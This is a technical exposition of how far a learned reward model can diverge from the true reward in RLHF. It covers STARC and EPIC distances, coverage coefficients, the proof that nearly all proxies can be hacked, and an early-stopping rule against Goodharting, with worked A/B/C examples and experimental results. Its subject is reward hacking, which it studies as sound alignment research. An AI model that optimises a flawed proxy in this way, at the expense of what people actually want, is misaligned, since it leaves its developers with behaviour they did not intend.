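STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) removes all three harmless changes for a given environment. One of its canonicalisation formulas, Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, uses a fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. Let V(s) be that policy's expected return from state s under the reward r. The standard version of r is then

c(r)(s,a,s′) = E[r(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

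where S′ is the random next state that follows action a in state s. The formula says how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow the fixed policy throughout, a quantity that reinforcement learning calls the advantage. The average over S′ removes S′-redistribution, and the values V absorb any shaping.

The next step divides each standard version by its size, and the last measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues allow many choices of size and distance. Skalse and Abate use a simple one. For each reward r, they consider all rewards that differ from r only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares, and scale it to length 1. They then halve the ordinary distance between the two resulting vectors, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

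Every STARC distance d satisfies an upper bound. If the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂).

The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the two rewards. Neither policy has to be optimal. If π₁ is the reference policy, for instance, the inequality limits how much true return a policy can lose relative to π₁ while appearing to improve on it. The proof applies the sup-norm argument of the previous section to the standardised rewards, so U still contains a factor of 1/(1−γ).

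The lower bound means that, for some policies π₁ and π₂, the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, but switching from π₁ to π₂ reduces J by at least L · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂), where L is another positive constant. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. But the policy that training finds need not belong to this worst-case pair.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for any two distances with both kinds of bound, each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. They conclude that their result is essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. But if the multiple is 100, a distance of 0.01 under one measure can be 1 under another. Two such measures may also differ on which of two proxies is closer to the true reward.

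### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distance measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They correlated each measure with the regret of policies that were optimal for one reward and evaluated under the other.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and the same norms as EPIC | 0.856 |
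| STARC with VAL and sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

The choice of norms also mattered, and a different choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. The experiment favours STARC, but random rewards are an easy test. They seldom behave the way Mirage does, agreeing almost everywhere but differing badly in one attractive place.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous states, where the distance has to be estimated by sampling. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose actual distance from it is 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, so they could help a developer choose between reward models. But a regret bound depends on the size of the distance, and an estimate of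 0.90 for two equivalent rewards gives no useful bound.

### What it costs to know the distance

STARC depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because computing VAL requires only sampled transitions, which reinforcement learning already needs. But if the samples come from simulated users who behave unlike real ones, the distance is computed for the wrong environment.

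Measuring the distance requires the true reward, which is a harder problem. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, though models trained on similar human judgements may share the same mistakes. They also suggest building one good stand-in for the true reward. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. To use this bound, someone must still establish the second distance.

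Theorists can use these distances without measuring them. Skalse and Abate study how far a reward inferred from a person's behaviour can be from their real reward when the inference uses a slightly wrong model of how people act. Their analysis suggests that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### The projected angle

To compare two rewards geometrically, the STARC paper by Skalse and colleagues treats each as a vector with one entry per transition and removes the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The projected angle θ is the angle between the remaining vectors. Every STARC distance lies between two positive constant multiples of θ, and Skalse and Abate's version of the distance equals sin(θ/2).

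The return is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward. Changing the policy moves the occupancy measure by some vector v. If the proxy return does not fall, v makes an angle of at most 90° with the proxy. The true reward is at an angle θ to the proxy, so v makes an angle of at most 90° + θ with the true reward. When θ is below 90°, the true return can therefore fall by at most |v| · |r| · sin θ, where |r| is the length of the projected true reward. When θ is above 90°, v can point directly away from the true reward and still raise the proxy return.

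With one prompt, projecting a reward means subtracting its plain average over the responses, because the only part to remove is a constant. In the A/B/C example, those averages are 0.6 for the true reward and 1 for the proxy.

| Response | True reward minus 0.6 | Proxy reward minus 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 |

The products add up to −0.16, and the two vectors have lengths 0.748 and 0.283. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.16/(0.748 × 0.283) = −0.756, so the angle is about 139°. Skalse and Abate's distance is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

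The angle also separates harmful errors from mild ones better than the sup-norm error does. For the earlier variant of the proxy that gives C a reward of −5, the sup-norm error is larger, but the angle is only about 9°. With one decision, |v| is at most √2, so the true return can fall by at most √2 × 0.748 × sin 9.2° ≈ 0.169. The worst case comes close to this limit. Under this proxy, a policy that always gives B scores higher than one that gives A about 97% of the time and C about 3%, but switching to B lowers the true return by about 0.167.

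With more responses, the same formula shows that a bound "up to constants" can be weak. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0. The proxy reward equals the true reward for every response except one, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1.1. The angle between the two rewards is about an eighth of a degree, yet the proxy-optimal policy always gives that response and has a regret of 1. The constant in the bound grows with the number of possible responses, and a language model has vastly more than a million.

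### Why almost every proxy reverses some preference

A developer might want a proxy that never ranks one policy strictly above another when the true reward ranks them strictly the other way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a pair of rewards unhackable. They prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

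If the angle between the projected rewards isn't zero, a small move in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. One such direction is the projected proxy minus the projected true reward, after both are scaled to length 1. A policy that gives every action some probability can move slightly in any direction, so it can always move in this one. Considering only nearly proxy-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones doesn't prevent this, because both sets still leave room for such moves.

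The theorem doesn't always hold for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy never reverses the owner's preference between two policies. But if the robot may also clean a room half the time, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic half the time above always cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner prefers the reverse.

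Skalse and colleagues prove that when the list is finite, some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward escapes in this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement by adding that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. They do all lie on one line when there are only two possible responses, and any non-trivial proxy then ranks all policies either correctly or in exactly the reverse order. The finite case is of little help for RLHF, because a language model's probabilities vary continuously.

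The theorem does not show that training will do harm. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal between two policies that training may never reach. It also counts cases where the proxy only underrates excellent behaviour. They suggest ignoring reversals that lose less true reward than some threshold. A bound based on the angle in effect does this by limiting how much true reward can be lost.

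### How a misleading proxy can correlate at 0.93

In the A/B/C example, the true reward and the proxy have a correlation of about 0.93 under the reference policy. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, in this case about 21°. This angle weights each response by its reference probability, while the projected angle weights all three responses equally.

A and B together make up 99.9% of the reference policy's responses and contribute about 0.0050 each to the covariance. C contributes −0.0003, because its probability is 0.1%. If all three responses are weighted equally, C's contribution is the largest and the correlation is −0.76, which corresponds to an angle of 139°. If C's reference probability rose to about 3.7%, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the correlation would fall to zero.

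The two numbers measure different things. The positive correlation means that a small amount of KL-penalised training from the reference policy raises the true return. The obtuse angle means that the same training would immediately lower the true return if it started from a policy that chose the three responses equally often. It also means that, at some policy, the change that lowers the true return fastest would raise the proxy return. Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop training, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to guarantee improvement over the reference policy.

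The correlation is easier to estimate, because developers can sample from the reference policy and have people score the results. But C has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1.

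## Why is low average error on the training data not enough?

A proxy can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about outcomes that are rare in the training data. Those errors do harm if training the policy makes these outcomes common. A policy's expected reward error is at most the average error on the data times the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of how often the policy produces an outcome to how often the data contain it. For long responses this ratio can reach hundreds of millions, so the bound may guarantee nothing even when the average error is low.

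### How error on the data carries over to a policy

Take a single prompt. Let μ(y) be the probability of response y in the data and π(y) its probability under the policy. The average error on the data is

e = Σ μ(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)|.

The policy's proxy return and true return differ by at most the same sum with π in place of μ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) connects the two sums:

Σ π(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)| = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · |r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ C(π) · e.

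Here C(π) is the coverage coefficient, the largest value of π(y)/μ(y). If the policy produces a response that never occurs in the data, C(π) is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

In the A/B/C example, suppose the data come from the reference policy. The proxy is wrong only about C, by 1.2, and C has a probability of 0.001, so the average error is 0.0012. A policy that always picks C has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.001 = 1,000. The inequality limits the proxy's average error under this policy to 1,000 × 0.0012 = 1.2, which equals the actual error. For a policy that always picks A, the coefficient is 2 and the limit is 0.0024.

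The three-term split from the sup-norm proof turns this into a regret bound. If π̂ is optimal for the proxy, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] · e.

In the example, the right-hand side is (2 + 1,000) × 0.0012 = 1.2024, and the actual regret is 1. Nearly all of the bound comes from the learned policy, because the data cover the best policy well but hardly contain the response that training has moved to. A developer can't know C(π̂) when the reward model is fitted, because it depends on the policy that training later produces.

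For tasks with several steps, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the same ratio over state-action pairs. It scales the occupancy measure to sum to 1, so an unscaled return has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ).

A similar bound holds for squared errors. The policy's expected error is at most the square root of the product of C(π) and the mean squared error on the data. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.00144, so the bound is again √(1,000 × 0.00144) = 1.2. Replacing the largest ratio with an average of the ratios gives the chi-squared bounds in a later section.

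### No threshold is safe for every dataset

Suppose a developer accepts any proxy whose average error is at most ε. One such proxy overrates a single outcome by ε/p, where p is that outcome's probability in the data, and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is p × ε/p = ε, so the developer accepts it. If the outcome's true reward is 0 and no true reward exceeds 1, the proxy ranks the outcome first whenever p is smaller than ε. Response C fits this pattern, with ε = 0.0012 and p = 0.001. If the developer lowers ε to one in a million, the same failure can still happen with an outcome rarer than one in a million.

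For one fixed dataset with finitely many possible responses, a safe threshold for average error exists. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 would guarantee an error below 0.1 on C and even smaller errors on A and B. But the threshold must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. With about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, and no amount of data could show that an average error is that small.

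Other averages also hide rare outcomes. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports that during pretraining, a language model's KL divergence, which is an average, can improve steadily while its coverage gets worse. Coverage concerns how likely the model is to produce a good response within N attempts. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the best, to succeed.

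### Held-out tests miss the same outcomes

Researchers usually test a machine learning model on data kept out of training. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they are likely to lack the same rare outcomes. When an outcome has a probability of one in a million, the chance that 100,000 independent samples all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. With 300,000 samples, more than all the responses that labellers ranked for InstructGPT, the chance is still about 74%. It takes about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once.

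A single comparison between C and another response is weak evidence of the error, because people's choices are noisy and the proxy's prediction for A against C is off by only 28 percentage points. On average, it takes about 18 such comparisons before the evidence favours the true reward over the proxy by 20 to 1. Only about one pair in 500 from the reference policy gives such a comparison, so a test would need about 9,000 comparisons in total to expose the error.

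A larger test set would help in this small example, but it would still average the error over the wrong distribution. Skalse and colleagues point out in the STARC paper that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on the test set's own distribution, and optimising the reward changes the distribution. In the example, the same proxy has an average error of 0.0012 before training and 1.2 afterwards. People scoring the trained policy's responses would find the mistake almost at once, but that test covers only that policy, so a developer who corrects the reward and trains again has to repeat it.

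### Small changes per token add up

Treating a whole response as one action removed the horizon from the sup-norm bound, but response length matters again once the bound depends on probability ratios. Liu, Shi and Sun write a language model's probability for a text as the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

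How much harm this can do depends on how the policy has changed. Suppose the trained policy always writes one particular 200-token response, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of about 91%. Although each token is likely, the reference policy would write the whole response only about once in 190 million attempts. The proxy could therefore overrate that response by one point and add only about five billionths of a point to the average error.

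Now suppose that two tokens are possible at every step, and that training moves their probabilities from 50/50 to 55/45. The largest ratio is still 1.1²⁰⁰, but it belongs to a single response that neither policy is likely to produce. A typical response from the trained policy is only about 2.7 times as probable as before. If no single error exceeds 1 and the average error under the reference policy is 0.001, the average under the trained policy can't exceed about 0.05, even if all the errors fall on the responses whose probability grew most. The coverage inequality gives a limit of 190,000 for the same case. The coefficient therefore greatly overstates the danger of small changes spread over many tokens, though it is accurate when training concentrates on a few responses.

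*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gap between the per-step coefficient and the coefficient for whole trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) can be as large as the product suggests. For any C ≥ 1 and any number of steps H, the paper constructs a task in which the per-step coefficient is C and the trajectory coefficient is C^H. With C = 2 and 20 steps, the trajectory coefficient is about a million.

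### Is Goodhart's law about approximation at all?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post, arguing that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation rather than approximation. The 2ε bound already shows that optimising a proxy that is accurate everywhere loses little true reward, so the failures must have another source. In the standard examples, the proxy stops being even roughly right once behaviour changes. The British paid for dead snakes, so people started farming snakes. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Wentworth thought that a theory that starts from a bound on the angle between the two rewards assumes away the central problem.

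One of the paper's authors replied that the disagreement depends on which distribution defines closeness. The angle gives the same weight to every state-action pair, including pairs that no ordinary policy visits. Two rewards may agree closely on what people do before the reward exists, when almost nobody farms snakes, and still be far apart by this measure. The author thought many cases of Goodharting are like this. On this view, the paper's results mainly help in designing training methods that keep estimating the distance during optimisation, though the author conceded that many of the quantities are hard to estimate. Another commenter found it strange to weight all pairs equally. The reply was that the weighting follows from the mathematics, and that it captures something about generalisation because it requires the rewards to be similar across most states and actions.

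The A/B/C example supports this reply, since its two rewards correlate strongly under the reference policy but negatively under equal weights. But agreement across most outcomes is not enough either. In the earlier example with a million responses, one overrated response caused a regret of 1 even though the angle was tiny. Under equal weights, a policy that always gives one response has a coverage coefficient of a million. Any fixed weighting has this weakness when there are many possible outcomes, because training can concentrate the policy on a few that carry little weight. Wentworth is right about what usually goes wrong, and the inequality adds a measure of how far closeness on one distribution carries over to another.

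Generalisation can also help the developer. The coverage coefficient allows the error on each response to be unrelated to the errors on all the others, while a real reward model scores new responses by features they share with old ones. Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient that accounts for this. For each reward function the model could represent, they divide the expected error in the reward difference between the target policy and a reference distribution by the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the data. Their coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It is at most the square root of the ordinary trajectory coefficient when the reference distribution is one of the two that supplied the comparisons, and it can be much smaller.

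Suppose the reward must be proportional to a single feature, with values of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. Comparisons between A and B are then enough to determine C's reward relative to theirs. For a policy that always picks C, the new coefficient is about 6, compared with √1,000 ≈ 32. This assumption rules out the misleading proxy, because no multiple of the feature ranks C above A and A above B. But the guarantee now depends on the true reward having the assumed form. A developer can't confirm that from the data, since a reward that departs from the form only on C would produce almost the same comparisons.

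### When no method can do without coverage

Lower bounds from offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, show where no training method can avoid the problem. Suppose that C never appears in the data and that its true reward is either 0 or 1.2. Always picking A gives a regret of 0.2 if C is worth 1.2, and always picking C gives a regret of 1 if C is worth 0. The best compromise is to pick C one time in six, which gives a regret of 1/6 in either case. No method can guarantee a lower regret, because the data are identical in both cases.

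Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of the best policy, and let the data contain N actions with their observed rewards, each between 0 and 1. If C* is at least 2, then for every method there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least a constant times

min(1, √(C*/N)).

The best action may appear in the data only about N/C* times, so an estimate of its reward is uncertain by about √(C*/N). A difference of that size between the best action and an alternative is too small to detect reliably from the data. Up to a constant factor, reducing regret to 0.1 takes about 200 observations when C* = 2 and about 100,000 when C* = 1,000.

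With S unrelated prompts, the lower bound becomes √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N, again up to a constant and capped at 1. The S/N term comes from prompts whose best response never appears in the data. Real language models apply what they learn from one prompt to others, which this version of the theory doesn't account for.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises such results by calling coverage of the best policy both necessary and sufficient. It goes too far in adding that if C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. Missing coverage of the best policy rules out a guarantee of near-optimality, but not necessarily a guarantee of improvement. If the best response were missing but the data contained plenty of A and B, a learner could still find that A beats the mixture. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their method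 competes with any policy that the data cover, whether or not it is the best.

The lower bounds also don't explain the failure in the original A/B/C example. The best policy there always picks A, so C* is only 2. Plain training failed because it chose a policy with a coefficient of 1,000. A later section explains how pessimism can avoid that choice.

Coverage of the best policy isn't always enough, either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in tasks with several steps, a learner may need impractically many samples even when the data have good coverage and the true value function is among the candidates the learner considers. A developer also can't calculate C*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the definition of C* involves the unknown best policy, so in practice people use substitutes such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes.

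In RLHF, a developer can at least compare the trained policy with the reference, because both models assign a probability to any response. Sampling responses from the trained policy and computing the ratio of the two probabilities for each one shows which ratios are typical. It won't show the largest ratio if the response that has it is too rare to appear in the sample.

### Feedback on whole sequences

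When people compare whole trajectories, good coverage of each step may not be enough. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and the data contain only left-then-right and right-then-left, equally often. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the step-by-step coefficient is 2. In one world, left earns 0.5 each time and right earns nothing, and in another the rewards are reversed. Both sequences in the data earn 0.5 in both worlds, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two worlds. Yet left-then-left earns 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of this type, where regret does not shrink as the data grow, and conclude that without further assumptions the data must cover whole trajectories.

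Later results show which assumptions help. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from a reward at each step, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that if the total reward is a sum over H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, their method has regret of order H²√(C/n) after n trajectories with one score each, where C is the step-by-step coefficient of the best policy. They also prove that the factor H² is unavoidable and that comparisons give the same leading rate up to constants.

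The two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. Ren and Xie assume that the data come from a policy that chooses each action based only on the current state. In the left-right example, such a policy would choose independently at each step, and a quarter of its trajectories would be left-then-left.

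This result is less useful for ordinary text than for an agent whose later situations don't depend on every earlier detail. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so coverage of the last step already means coverage of the complete response, and the product of 200 ratios appears again.

Ren and Xie also show that learning can be much harder when a task counts only if every step succeeds. The total reward is then a product of zeros and ones, and any method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a task of H steps, even if the step-by-step coefficient stays constant. An agent that picks at random between two actions at each step, only one of which works, completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. Every failed attempt gets the same label, whether the agent chose wrongly once or 20 times.

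### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

The obvious remedy is to keep sampling from the policy during training and ask people about its new responses. In the A/B/C example, revealing the proxy's error takes about 9,000 sampled pairs from the reference policy, but fewer than 40 from a policy that picks A and C equally often.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a more general advantage of sampling from the latest policy. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In the worst case, any method that uses only comparisons sampled from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² of them to reach accuracy ε, where C measures how well the policies near the target cover it. Sampling from the latest policy in each round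 reduces the total to about C · ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C drops from 10,000 to about 5, ignoring constants.

Fresh data don't remove C itself, because the first batches still come from a policy that rarely produces the responses in question. The proof also assumes that the policy class is simple and that the labels follow the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on one AI annotator's judgements can cause overfitting.

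Coverage may also shrink during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that convergence depends on how often the current policy still produces the best responses, and that good initial coverage may not last. Once a policy has stopped producing A, it will generate no more comparisons that show A is better.

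## Can optimisation be stopped before the true reward falls?

Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can be stopped before the true return falls if we know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. This holds whichever reward within that angle is the true one. In their experiments, however, stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment, and nobody has a reliable way to find the angle for a language model.

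### Policies as points, rewards as directions

If we treat a policy's occupancy measure as the coordinates of a point, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but possibly with many more dimensions. Its corners are the points for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The point for any other policy is a weighted average of corners.

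With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A−1) dimensions. Two states and two actions give four coordinates, but the policies fill only a two-dimensional figure. A single prompt with three possible responses gives a triangle with one corner for each response.

The return is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward, so a reward acts as a direction in this space. Moving a policy's point along the projected reward raises the return as fast as possible, and moving it at right angles to that direction leaves the return unchanged. The best policy is the one whose point lies farthest in the reward's direction.

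Steepest ascent moves the point in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy, so the path is straight. When the path reaches a face, some probability has hit zero and can't fall further, so the path turns and runs along the face. The whole path is therefore a series of straight segments. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow it roughly, though whether language-model training does is a separate question.

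### Why the true return turns down at a boundary

If the angle θ between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is below 90°, both returns rise along the first straight piece of the path. After the path turns, its new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

The original proxy in the A/B/C example is 139° from the true reward, so a milder one illustrates this better. Keep the true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, and let the proxy swap the first two, giving 0.8, 1 and 0. Both rewards agree that C is bad and disagree only about which good response is better. The angle between them is 21.8°, and both projected rewards have length 0.748. Starting from a policy that picks the three responses equally often, steepest ascent passes through these points:

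| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First boundary | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

At first, training mostly removes C, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once C is gone, the only way to raise the proxy return is to replace A with B, which lowers the true return.

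Whether the true reward can fall at a boundary depends on the angle at which the path meets it. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out of the face. After the turn, the path makes an angle of 90° − φ with the proxy, so its angle with the true reward is at most 90° − φ + θ. This can exceed 90° only if θ is larger than φ. In the example, φ is 10.9° and θ is 21.8°, so a fall was possible. A proxy less than 10.9° from the true reward could not have caused a fall at this boundary.

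Along the path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases. If a later piece were steeper than an earlier one, a shortcut across both would have been steeper than the earlier one, and the path would have followed it. So the path turns further from the direction of the proxy reward as it continues, which leaves more room for the true return to fall. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why Goodharting becomes more likely as optimisation goes on.

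### A test for a safe step

Suppose training is about to move from policy π₁ to policy π₂. Let d be the difference between their occupancy measures, |d| the length of the move, and |r̂| the length of the projected proxy. Theorem 1 of the paper gives an exact condition for danger. Some reward within θ of the proxy ranks π₂ below π₁ if and only if

[Ĵ(π₂) − Ĵ(π₁)] / |d| < sin(θ) · |r̂|.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement. To prove the theorem, let α be the angle between the move d and the proxy. The proxy gain is |d| · |r̂| · cos α, so the condition is equivalent to cos α < sin θ, or α + θ > 90°.

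Suppose first that α + θ is at most 90°. The proxy is at an angle α to the move d, and every candidate true reward is within θ of the proxy, so every candidate is within α + θ of d. No candidate's dot product with d can then be negative, so no candidate's return falls.

If α + θ is more than 90°, the move lowers the return under at least one permitted candidate. To construct one, start with a reward that points the same way as the proxy and rotate it directly away from the move until the angle between them just exceeds 90°. This takes a rotation of less than θ, so the rotated reward is still permitted.

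The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°. At 180° the true reward could be the exact negative of the proxy, yet sin 180° = 0, so the condition would allow every move that raises the proxy return.

### The stopping rule at 30 degrees

The optimiser tests each step before taking it, and stops before the first one whose proxy gain per unit of movement is below sin(θ) · |r̂|. Every earlier step passed this test, so none of them lowered the true return.

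For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy return is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate. This happens when the path is more than 60° from the proxy's direction. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.748 = 0.374. The proxy return rises by 0.748 per unit of movement along the first piece of the path, so training continues. It would rise by 0.141 along the second piece, so training stops at the boundary, where the true return is 0.889, compared with 0.8 at the end of the path.

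This follows the formula in the paper's Corollary 1. The pseudocode reverses the inequality in both the preprint and the published version. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would usually stop before the first step, because a first step straight along the proxy has the largest possible gain.

The guarantee doesn't depend on steepest ascent, because Theorem 1 applies to any two policies. With another algorithm, the rule may stop optimisation at a worse point, but still before the true reward falls.

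Stopping early can forgo gains in true return. If people in the example really preferred B, the proxy would be exactly right and stopping at the boundary would lose 0.089. Of all the directions within 30° of this proxy, optimising along the next piece would lower true return for about a third and raise it for the rest.

### The best policy in the worst case

Corollary 1 also claims that the stopped policy has the highest worst-case return of any policy on the path, provided that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases. This is correct if training stops at the first turn but can fail if it stops at a later one, because the reward whose return is about to fall may not be the one whose return has improved least so far. With θ = 30°, suppose the path runs along a face at 50° to the proxy and then along one of that face's edges at 65°. The rule stops training before the edge because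 65° is more than 60°. Yet the smallest improvement over the start, across all rewards within 30° of the proxy, would have kept growing for a while.

Proposition 4 finds the best worst case directly, among all policies and not just those on one path. Split a policy's displacement from the starting point into a distance a in the proxy's direction and a distance b sideways. A true reward of the same length as the proxy, but tilted by up to θ in the worst way, improves by

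|r̂| · (a · cos θ − b · sin θ).

Dividing by the constant |r̂| · cos θ leaves a − b · tan θ as the quantity to maximise. Karwowski and colleagues measure a and b from the origin, which for a single prompt is equivalent to measuring from the policy that picks every response equally often. For a fixed θ, every local maximum of this function is also a global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps improving it finds the global maximum.

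In the example with θ = 30°, the stopping point, where a = 0.416 and b = 0, guarantees the largest improvement over the starting policy. The true return rises by at least 0.269 for any true reward within 30° of the proxy and of equal length. Always choosing B has the highest proxy return but guarantees an improvement of only 0.115.

### How much regret remains

Proposition 5 limits the regret that remains after stopping. For rewards of length 1, the regret is at most

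diameter − |ηₙ − η₀| · cos θ,

where the diameter is the greatest distance between two points of the polytope, and η₀ and ηₙ are the occupancy measures at the start and at the stopping point. The diameter limits how much true return there was to gain, and the second term is what training has already gained.

The second term is correct only until the path first turns. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.3, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0. The angle θ is then 43.5°, and full steepest ascent from equal probabilities ends at A. Scaled by the length of the true reward, the formula gives a regret bound of 0.60, but the actual regret is 0.7. A piece of the path with length ℓ, at an angle α to the proxy, raises the true return by at least ℓ · cos(α + θ). A safe version of the formula replaces the second term with the sum of these amounts over all the pieces.

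Even when the formula is valid, it is loose. In the earlier example, it gives 0.77 at the stopping point, where the actual regret is 0.11.

For tasks with many steps, the diameter also makes the bound depend on the horizon again. The paper gives 2/(1−γ) as a crude limit on the diameter, which is 200 at γ = 0.99. Because occupancy measures are never negative, this can be tightened to √2/(1−γ), or about 141. In a task with 10,000 state-action pairs, each with a true reward of 0.01 or −0.01, the reward vector has length 1. Every return then lies between −1 and 1, so regret can't exceed 2, and a bound that starts from 141 is almost useless to a developer.

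### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial environments in which they knew both rewards:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where an agent moves or waits until it reaches one of two end cells
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where the agent may slip off
- random environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions
- branching trees with a depth of 2 to 9

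They drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually shrinks the bonus. The other picks actions with probabilities that depend exponentially on their values, and gradually increases the preference for the best actions.

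The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 runs. This rate depends heavily on how the researchers generated proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real reward models cause Goodharting. The drops tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward (correlation 0.29) and, very weakly, for longer horizons (0.07). The number of states made no clear difference.

The paper reports no drop in true reward in any run with the stopping rule. The rule's code failed numerically in 320 runs, about 1%, which the table of losses excludes. The losses below are for the randomness bonus; the other method's means and medians are within about two percentage points of these.

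| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

Averaged over all these runs, stopping early lost about 26% of the true reward. It helped mainly where Goodharting would have been severe. Among the runs with a drop, the paper's fitted line implies that stopping increased true reward on average once the drop exceeded about 21% of the range of returns. Losses were also smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The authors recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding Goodharting is essential, and accept that plain optimisation may give a higher true return.

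### Getting a better reward instead of stopping

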